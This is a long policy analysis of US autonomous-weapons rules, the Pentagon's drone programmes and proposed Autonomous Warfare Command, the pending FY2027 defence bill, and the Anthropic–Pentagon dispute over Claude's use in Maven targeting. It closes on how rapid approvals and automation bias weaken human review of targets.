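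An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to software that learns from data. Ukrainian engineers, for example, retrain their drones' recognition models whenever conditions at the front change. An American force could not keep up if every retraining required six signatures, but if no retraining required them, the weapon in use would soon differ from the one approved. The directive lets officials judge which changes are substantial, but it requires new testing of changes whether or not they need a new review.

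The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any official who would otherwise have to sign off. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on a waiver. A waiver removes only the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, so the basic design rule, the general testing requirements and the legal review required of each military service still apply.

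### What skips the review

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are the largest class exempt from senior review. A drone with target lock, for example, is exempt because its operator picks the target.

The exemption for local defence lets weapons choose targets by themselves when protecting staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, from attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers. An operator must be able to watch the weapon and stop it, and it may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. The Phalanx gun fits this description well. The weapon does not have to be at the base it protects, so a network of interceptors spread over a region could qualify.

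Another exemption applies the same idea to defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that target equipment without using lethal or physical force, such as a jammer that selects which radar to jam.

The local-defence exemption covers only weapons that target equipment, so an automatic gun meant to shoot attacking soldiers would need the senior review. This restriction offers less protection to people inside equipment. An aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew aboard, so the restriction would not have stopped a Patriot battery from firing at a Tornado that its software had misclassified as a missile.

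The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides manually by wire or laser. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's network would need no approval under the directive, no matter how freely it chose its targets. Other rules govern cyber operations, but the directive leaves out the military systems that a combination ban would restrict most tightly.

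### Two imagined weapons

Suppose the Army wants a drone to attack supply lorries 100 kilometres behind the front. It will search a square 10 kilometres on each side for half an hour and hit any military lorry it recognises. The enemy jams the area, so the designers leave out the radio.

The commander chooses the area but not the individual lorries. Choosing a "specific target group" would keep the drone semi-autonomous, but under the directive a general class or type of target does not count as one. "Military lorries in this square" is a type of target, so the drone is autonomous. It needs both reviews because it isn't defending anything and so no exemption applies.

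At the first review, officials would have to consider how the drone distinguishes an army lorry from a farmer's, and what it does when its half hour ends. They might approve it only for open country. The Army would probably need a new review before using it over a town or adding fuel tankers to its targets.

Suppose the Air Force wants interceptor drones for an air base where 2,000 people work. Software tracks incoming attack drones, chooses which to hit and launches the interceptors. An operator watches a screen and can call off any interception. This system is also autonomous, but it meets every condition for the local-defence exemption. The programme office records why the exemption applies before development and again before fielding, and the system goes through ordinary testing, legal review and purchasing.

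| | Lorry-hunting drone | Base interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | Software | Software |
| Can an operator stop an attack? | No | Yes |
| Purpose | Attack behind the front | Defence of a base with people on it |
| Senior review | Before development and before fielding | None |
| Testing and legal review | Yes | Yes |

Software selects targets with the same autonomy in both weapons. The interceptors are exempt from the review because of their purpose, their kind of target and the operator at the screen. If a commander sent them to hunt drones above the enemy's launch sites, they would no longer be defending the base. The directive requires senior approval before commanders use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

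The lorry-hunting drone can carry on without a radio because the 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications. It requires only that a weapon stop or ask for help if it cannot finish an attack as its commander intended, and this commander intended the drone to work alone. Under the 2012 version, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost contact could not attack targets an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text drops that rule, but its definitions have much the same effect, because a drone designed to pick new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs the review. Developers must also plan for failures caused by jamming and degraded communications.

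### "A human is always in the loop"

In June 2026, a Defense Department official described the policy differently, saying the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The directive explains how to get approval for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". If the phrase has its usual meaning, that a person approves each attack, the official's statement about the directive is wrong.

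The official's claim could be true in a looser sense, since a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains responsible for it. The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software, which is consistent with the directive. But a person also decides to launch a Russian V2U, and most people would not say that a human is in the loop when it picks its own target. The US military may never have used a weapon that nobody could stop, but the policy does not require that someone be able to stop a weapon.

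The official's mistake is common. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's own National Defense University, describes the directive as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a US requirement "that doesn't even exist". Part of the trouble is that "the loop" is a loose term. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), which argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI, describes it as a general way of referring to a decision-making process.

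A legislator who wrongly believes that the directive already guarantees a human decision on every strike has little reason to vote for a law requiring one. The same mistake could distort the debate about the coming revision, since critics might accuse the Pentagon of removing a protection that never existed.

### The 2012 original, the 2023 update and Trump's order

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The 2012 text already included the design rule, the two-stage review and an exemption for local defence.

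The 2023 update clarified which office does what, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and required weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon system. The definition of an autonomous weapon changed from one that acts without a "human operator" to one that acts without "an operator", which means little because the new text defines an operator as a person. A more substantial change extended the exemptions, which in 2012 had covered the defence of crewed platforms and bases, to the defence of uncrewed vehicles.

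Trump gave the order on 5 June 2026 in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which also sets terms for companies that supply AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it after that. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

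That policy tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review could easily be considered one. But it also requires them to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, which the memorandum defines for controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading of that definition would rule out the lorry-hunting drone, since nobody can monitor it after launch, while a loose reading would allow it as long as someone studied the wreckage afterwards and corrected the software before the next flight. The memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to remove people from decisions about force, but it doesn't guarantee their involvement either.

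Yearly reviews are useful when the technology changes this fast. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy in this field can be outdated within six months. But weapons take years to develop. If three years pass between a weapon's first and second reviews, the rules could change three times, and the developer would not know which definition the weapon had to meet.

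Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon could already have finished a revision without publishing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so some legislators may learn of a revision before the public does.

### Who wants which changes

CSIS proposes the largest change to the definition. It argues that an autonomous weapon now includes both the drone or missile that does the damage and the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

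The directive's current text handles such software badly. If a program like Delta sent an attack drone at a lorry with no officer involved, the drone's manufacturer could call the drone semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives. The program's developer could call the program a planning aid because it carries no explosives, and the directive does not cover planning aids because they are not weapon systems. A careful official would treat the two as one autonomous weapon, because no operator selected the lorry. But the text does not state this explicitly, and separate offices may buy the drone and the program.

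CSIS is right about this gap, but its remedy could be too broad. Software that only recommends targets is already common, and if every such program needed six signatures, reviewers would soon have more cases than they could study. A narrower rule could cover software that sends a weapon at a target without an operator's decision, and exclude software that only shows the target on a map.

The House Armed Services Committee has taken a position similar to that of CSIS. Its defence bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

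Just Security prefers to keep the existing categories and tighten their definitions. That would be quicker, and it would help with cases like the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. A revised definition could set how long a "specific target group" remains specific after someone last saw it. Tighter definitions would help less with planning software, because it is unclear whether the directive covers it at all.

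Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, is more concerned with how the Pentagon makes the revision. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, has staff dedicated to preventing and investigating civilian harm. He told NOTUS that taking people out of such decisions makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. Better target recognition would not answer that objection and might strengthen it, because a government may be more willing to use a weapon it believes is precise.

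Horowitz is less worried about the revision because he expects armed forces to insist on weapons that work reliably. That is plausible for failures that hurt the force itself, such as a drone attacking its own side's vehicles, but less convincing for failures that mostly hurt others, as Russia's persistence with the V2U suggests. Horowitz still thinks Congress could usefully pass a law that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force.

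Human Rights Watch disagrees that review is enough. Since 2012 it has campaigned for a treaty prohibiting weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and it also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its treaty would almost certainly outlaw the lorry-hunting drone, regardless of its test results. The base interceptors would be more likely to remain legal, because they attack machines while an operator watches. A treaty would also bind later governments, unlike an internal policy. The US government does not support a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, it argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. The two positions are partly about different things, since a weapon could be more accurate on average and still leave nobody clearly answerable for a particular death.

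### What Congress knows and what it may require

Congress has never banned autonomous weapons, but its defence authorisation acts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 each added a reporting duty. The act for 2024 requires the 30-day notice of changes to the directive, which must explain the reasons for them. The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the review. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, this notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It may include a classified annex.

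The authorisation bill for 2027 could turn much of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. It would write the existing review process into statute, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by revising a directive. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and did not want to discourage autonomous weapons in general.

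The bill also explains what human judgement requires, which the directive never does. Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, have a fail-safe for returning to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. If Congress applied these conditions to every autonomous weapon, the bill would be stricter than the directive, under which officials can approve a weapon that nobody can stop. The lorry-hunting drone would fail because it has no radio. Adding one might be enough for it to pass, since its design would then allow supervision even if jamming prevented it in practice. The radio would make little difference on a jammed battlefield, but an operator could use it to call off an attack once the jamming stopped.

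O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, contributed a provision on "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force. Small Wars Journal (2026) published the interpretation that this provision would in effect override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That probably overstates its effect, because the memorandum does not order anyone to remove people, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each of its attacks. The requirements for supervision and intervention would do more to keep people involved. Kelly voted against the whole bill in committee, citing its $1.15 trillion price and a lack of transparency.

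The House version is shorter. It requires the Pentagon to update its directive and lists many of the same issues, but leaves the Pentagon to decide most of them.

Neither version was law as of 6 December 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin debate, which needed 60 votes in favour, had failed by 50 to 46. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion to take up the bill on 27 July, but no public report by 6 December showed that the Senate had passed it or that the two chambers had agreed on a text. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

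The bill can still pass despite the delay, since each of the previous five authorisation bills became law in the second half of December. But the House attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility to its version, which is likely to make a compromise harder. If the bill is unfinished when this Congress ends in early January, the next Congress would have to start again.

### What a review can stop

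The directive probably most influences people who rank well below the officials who provide the six signatures. An engineer who adds automatic target selection to an existing drone makes it a weapon that needs senior approval, even if the change is only a software update. A commander may not switch a defensive weapon to attack without that approval. The easiest way for a programme to avoid the delay of a review is to let an operator choose the target, which reduces accuracy only slightly in attacks near the front. The review requirement can therefore prevent some unnecessary autonomy even if officials never refuse approval.

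The same incentive encourages developers to describe borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. A programme office has reason to call a loose collection of vehicles a "specific target group", or to treat its targeting program as only a planning aid. Clearer definitions would make the review harder to avoid, whichever of the proposed changes the Pentagon adopts.

The testing requirements are the most demanding part of the procedure, but they depend on having enough testers. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its independent office of operational testing by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make that office check that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. With far fewer testers, the four officials who sign would have to rely more on the developer's claims.

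The directive does very little to restrain the Pentagon's top leaders. The president could replace the under secretaries who sign approvals, or the deputy secretary who can waive the review, if they refused a weapon he wanted. Senior approval does ensure that particular people know about the weapon and are accountable for it, which may make them careful even when nobody can overrule them. The reporting laws add to that pressure, though they do not let congressional committees veto a weapon.

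Outsiders have almost no way to judge how careful the officials have been. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Even a published list of approvals would be hard to interpret, because a lack of refusals could mean that officials approve everything or that developers submit only weapons they are sure will pass. To tell which, outsiders would need figures on applications, withdrawals, refusals and waivers, and on the changes that reviewers demanded.

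The review's requirements are the same however general a weapon's software is. The closest the text comes to addressing generality is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, which requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. A model that recognises lorries can easily meet this requirement, but a general-purpose model fits it poorly because its uses are open-ended. Officials could still approve a general-purpose model for one defined use, such as selecting targets for a drone, and its wider abilities would not by themselves trigger further review.

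## From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has changed how it organises and pays for drones faster than it has changed its rules on what they may do. In August 2023 it started Replicator, a programme budgeted at about $1 billion. By the autumn of 2026 it wanted more than 50 times as much for Replicator's successor and was planning a military command for autonomous warfare.

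Congress had approved very little of that money, most of which would pay for drones, defences against drones, and supplying troops under attack. The plans therefore commit the United States much more firmly to using drones in large numbers than to letting them choose their targets. But a force with millions of drones would struggle to find enough pilots, which would strengthen the case for handing more of the work to software.

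### Thousands of drones in two years

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She wanted the armed forces to have thousands of "attritable" (cheap enough to lose) autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Replicator also aimed to develop a fast purchasing process that the Pentagon could reuse.

Hicks said Replicator would help overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Thousands of cheap drones would give China more targets to find and might force it to use missiles that cost far more than the drones they destroyed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, wants drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" where Chinese forces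 could hardly operate.

The point about cost is sound, as Ukraine's trouble with using expensive missiles against cheap Shahed drones suggests. The point about numbers is weaker, because Chinese companies make most of the world's small drones and China could field large numbers of its own. Distance is also a problem. Guam, a major American base, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan, so a battery-powered drone that flies 20 kilometres is useless in a fight over Taiwan unless a ship, an aircraft or troops already near the strait bring it within range.

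By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of machines, not thousands. T.S. Allen, who ran its first phase until earlier that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and had "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The headline of Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, gives Allen's verdict, which is generous because the drones on contract had not yet been delivered. The exact target is classified, so outsiders can't tell how far short the programme fell.

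The Washington Times spoke to a dozen people who had worked on Replicator or followed it closely, and they blamed different things. Some said the Pentagon's buying process could not turn contracts into deliveries within two years. Others said the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, had favoured new companies whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as a low-priority leftover from the Biden years. Responsible Statecraft cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that also found technical glitches and trouble getting the systems to work together. These explanations could all be true, though people who worked on a programme have reasons to blame somebody else. In The Washington Times' account, nobody blamed the senior review of autonomous weapons.

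Replicator's machines were also cheap only by American standards. If $1 billion bought 3,000 of them, each cost about $330,000 on average, including software and development. In December 2025, the Army announced that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. That is about $2,900 each.

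### How much of Replicator was autonomous

The Pentagon officially described all of Replicator's machines as autonomous, but it used the word for any machine that can fly or swim a route without constant steering. It has named only some of the systems it bought, and few of those seem to choose their own targets, as an autonomous weapon does under the department's directive.

| System | Main job | Who chooses a target? |
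|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Flies to an area and dives on a vehicle | Operator, on live video |
| Altius-600 | Scouting, or attack in an armed version | Operator, in the practice Anduril has described |
| Ghost-X | Scouting | Nobody; it is normally unarmed |
| C-100 | Scouting and carrying loads | Nobody, unless a unit arms it |
| Dive-LD | Underwater survey and surveillance | Nobody; it is normally unarmed |

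The Altius is the doubtful case, since its class depends on the modes its developer offers.

Software that Replicator bought later could matter more than any of these machines. Seven companies supplied programs for autonomy and commanding groups of drones. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service said this phase would probably focus on helping machines work together "to create lethal effects". An operator can still pick every target if the software only divides up routes and search areas. But if it also assigns targets without human approval, the drones and the software together amount to an autonomous weapon. The public descriptions are too vague to show which it does.

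In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for use. Experts told Bajak that faster computing and communication between machines would inevitably turn people into supervisors, especially of swarms. That forecast is reasonable for large groups of drones, but Replicator did not deliver enough drones to test it.

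### A request for $54.6 billion

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drones to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), and its counter-drone work to a separate task force. DAWG tests drones and software with the companies that make them and passes what works to the armed services. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $225.9 million. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

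Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the Pentagon put $1 billion of the request in the regular defence budget and the other $53.6 billion in a proposed reconciliation bill, a kind of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said reconciliation gave the department more choice about when to spend the money, and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. It was also risky, because that money would arrive only if Congress passed the extra bill.

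Oliverio gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Personnel and institutional systems | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, meaning machines that coordinate with one another, is plainly meant to make machines more independent. That is still about 20 times DAWG's whole 2026 budget. Some of the other money will also pay for autonomy, because many new drones come with software that can steer or recognise objects. But an army could spend most of the $53.6 billion on piloted drones, jammers and supply vehicles without breaking an autonomy ban, even if the ban were read strictly.

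The 240-fold increase also overstates how quickly the Pentagon's drone spending would grow, because it compares a small research office's budget with a fund that would pay for purchases across all the services. For fiscal year 2026, the whole department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The comparable request for 2027 was about $75 billion, or four to five times as much, although the categories do not match exactly. The *FY2027 Budget Request* from the Department of War, the Pentagon's new secondary name, also describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment.

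### What Congress has approved

The House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee each backed the small part of the request, the $1 billion in the regular budget, which would more than quadruple DAWG's funds. None of their bills had become law by 3 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), and Congress had not enacted any of the $53.6 billion either. The Senate committee's bill would restrict DAWG's spending, along with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier laws required.

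The fiscal year then began under a stopgap law instead of a new defence budget. More than 150 new military programmes faced delays as a result, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Breaking Defense reporting. Such laws normally hold spending near the previous year's level, which for DAWG means a budget closer to $226 million than to $54.6 billion.

The larger sum will be hard to get through Congress. On 22 July the House passed a budget blueprint, the first step towards a reconciliation bill, but *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (McDaniel, 2026) describes the blueprint's purpose as paying for the war with Iran and carrying out parts of Trump's election bill. Breaking Defense had warned in April that prospects were dim because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November. Democrats won in those elections, so Republicans probably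 have only until early January to pass such a bill by themselves.

In October, Hegseth publicly asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. This is probably the $53.6 billion request, rounded down, because the Congressional Research Service lists the $53.6 billion as money that would come through reconciliation. Oliverio, however, treats the two as separate.

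### From an office to a command

DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that the United States also needed a different kind of organisation (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026). He pointed to Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own drones, trains operators and develops tactics outside the normal army structure. Rubicon is a good model for learning quickly, but it does little to support the case for machines that choose targets, because it is best known for piloted drones, many of them controlled through fibre-optic cables.

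In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, which sits beneath an existing command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and proposed a full command under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the start of July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager to oversee both drones and counter-drone systems and report directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

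On 30 September, Hegseth adopted the larger plan and announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of work. Normally the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip those forces. Hegseth wants AutoWarCom to have "service-like authorities" so that the people who fight with drones also control how the military buys them.

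A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also announced new job specialties in each service to give "autonomous warfighters" a career path, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own headquarters under the command.

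West and Strasiser set dates for all this in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. By 4 December the project was to send instructions to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers. It must discuss the proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin some of its work (initial operational capability) by 1 October 2027.

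### What needs legislation

Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorisation by statute. The need is clearest for powers like those of a military service. In the 1980s, Congress gave Special Operations Command, the closest precedent, its own budget and the power to buy equipment. AutoWarCom would need similar laws to control money that now goes to the services. The Senate committee's proposal could provide a legal basis, but it is part of the defence bill that has stalled in the Senate.

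Without a new law, Hegseth can move offices, create job specialties and order the services to cooperate. General law also lets the president establish combatant commands, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, so a headquarters with weaker powers may be possible even if Congress does nothing. The November memo says that if legislation doesn't come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation is less durable than a statute because the next secretary can quickly reverse it.

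Congress still has to fund the command, and the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) names two possible obstacles, funding and force structure, meaning how the military organises and staffs its units.

### How firmly money and careers set a direction

A command would make the drone investment much harder to undo than a programme does. A four-star commander can argue for the budget every year. Soldiers who specialise in robotics will want promotions and units to lead, and companies that build factories will want more orders. Hegseth calls the $50 billion a one-time investment, but drones wear out and their software goes out of date, so replacing them will take more money.

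Replicator's history is the best evidence that none of this is sure to last. It had the deputy defence secretary's support, about $1 billion and a public deadline, yet it lost its institutional home and its priority when the administration changed. Its defenders reply that its methods survived. Doug Beck, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, told The Washington Times that Hegseth's later reforms of Pentagon buying took the same effort further. Both views are plausible, since the programme missed its target but demand for cheap drones outlived it.

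Career interests might also slow the move to autonomy. A branch full of trained drone pilots has an interest in keeping pilots useful, and its members will know from experience when the software makes mistakes. The effect depends largely on whether the new specialties mainly teach people to fly drones or to supervise groups of them.

The Army could fly its planned small drones by hand. If it used all 340,000 in a 90-day war and each crew of four launched five a day, it would need about 760 crews, or 3,000 soldiers. Hegseth expects the military to have millions of attack drones in later years. Using five million in the same 90 days would take about 44,000 people, roughly a tenth of the active-duty Army. That is possible, but it would require enough people to make group control very attractive. Group control would become attractive sooner if the drones had to attack all at once.

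Poor software is a more immediate obstacle. CSIS finds that each service is building its own system for combining data and directing forces, although the Pentagon chose Maven as the common one in March 2026. Drone makers add control programs that work mainly with their own machines. In May, the Army held a software sprint called Operation Jailbreak to get such systems to exchange data, but CSIS considers the effort a patch on a fragmented design. CSIS also finds that, despite the marketing, nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out the route, the target and the attack by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

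These failures keep people involved, though clumsily. If an Army drone finds a lorry and the Navy has the nearest attack drone, but their software cannot exchange data, an officer has to pass on the target and can question it. CSIS wants DAWG to build a single orchestration layer that works with every service's drones. This would remove needless delays but, as with Delta, it would also make the officer easier to leave out. A command that buys the software and writes the tactics could decide whether to require a person's approval before each strike.

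The choice also depends on rules that Hegseth can change without Congress. At the October event where he asked for the $50 billion, he told officials, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away." The directive on autonomous weapons is one such internal policy, though Oliverio does not report that Hegseth named it.

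## General-purpose models in targeting and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to the armed forces can write its own limits into the contract. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its general-purpose model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and had replaced Claude by October. It has so far won one of two court cases over the label.

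The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude for either purpose. It used the model to help people analyse intelligence and find targets, which Anthropic accepted. The dispute was about whether a supplier may prohibit a lawful use. Neither side's terms addressed how carefully officers can check the targets that software proposes, which was already a problem.

### From sensor data to an approved target

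The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project, started in 2017, to find objects in drone video. It now collects satellite images, video, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. Special-purpose software marks possible vehicles, launchers and buildings in the images, and each detection appears on a shared map.

An analyst opens a detection, compares it with other evidence, and either rejects it or nominates it as a target. Staff check the target against a list of protected sites, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice. Maven suggests which aircraft, ship or gun could hit the target. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, the order goes to the unit that will fire.

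A language model adds to object recognition the ability to summarise hundreds of reports, answer an analyst's questions about them, and help rank targets. Nobody has published a full account of what Claude did inside Maven. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carries a BBC report, says Claude analysed intelligence data. According to Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief, Maven, with Claude embedded in it, provided targeting and target prioritisation in Iran.

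Weapons remain semi-autonomous when officers approve their targets this way. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public sign that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the military used Claude in the operation, but the public accounts do not establish what the military used it for.

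There is better evidence that the military used Claude in the Iran war. The war began on 28 February, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relays a CBS News report that the military used Claude anyway. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer confirmed that forces in Iran were using Anthropic products and said it would take more than a month to start replacing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

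US Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace is weak evidence of how long people spent on each target, since planners had probably prepared many of them weeks earlier.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials reported that well over 100 people had been killed, most of them pupils. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it, and the inquiry reportedly attributed the error to the planners' use of out-of-date data. The reported findings do not include any claim that Claude or another language model contributed to the error.

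The strike is still relevant to how such models are used, because a model summarising the same outdated records would have repeated the mistake. Someone who compared the target with a recent satellite image might have caught it, but a second person who read only the model's summary would not have.

### When advice becomes a decision

An officer's approval protects people only if the officer might refuse. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that one US targeting officer could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described an Army corps that aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The corps had about 20 people doing work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 split the decisions equally, each would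 have 72 seconds per decision.

An officer may be able to judge in 45 seconds whether the object in a photograph is a tank, but checking a model's summary of 40 intelligence reports would mean reading them, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes a report. The summary saves time because the officer does not do that reading.

Ranking can take decisions away from people too. If a model ranks 500 possible targets and an officer has an hour, enough to review only the top 80, the model has in effect set aside the other 420. The officer can refuse any of the 80 but will not notice a more urgent target at number 300.

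Experiments show that people often defer to machines even when they have evidence that the machine is wrong. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, its users missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent of its users followed it, although accurate instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

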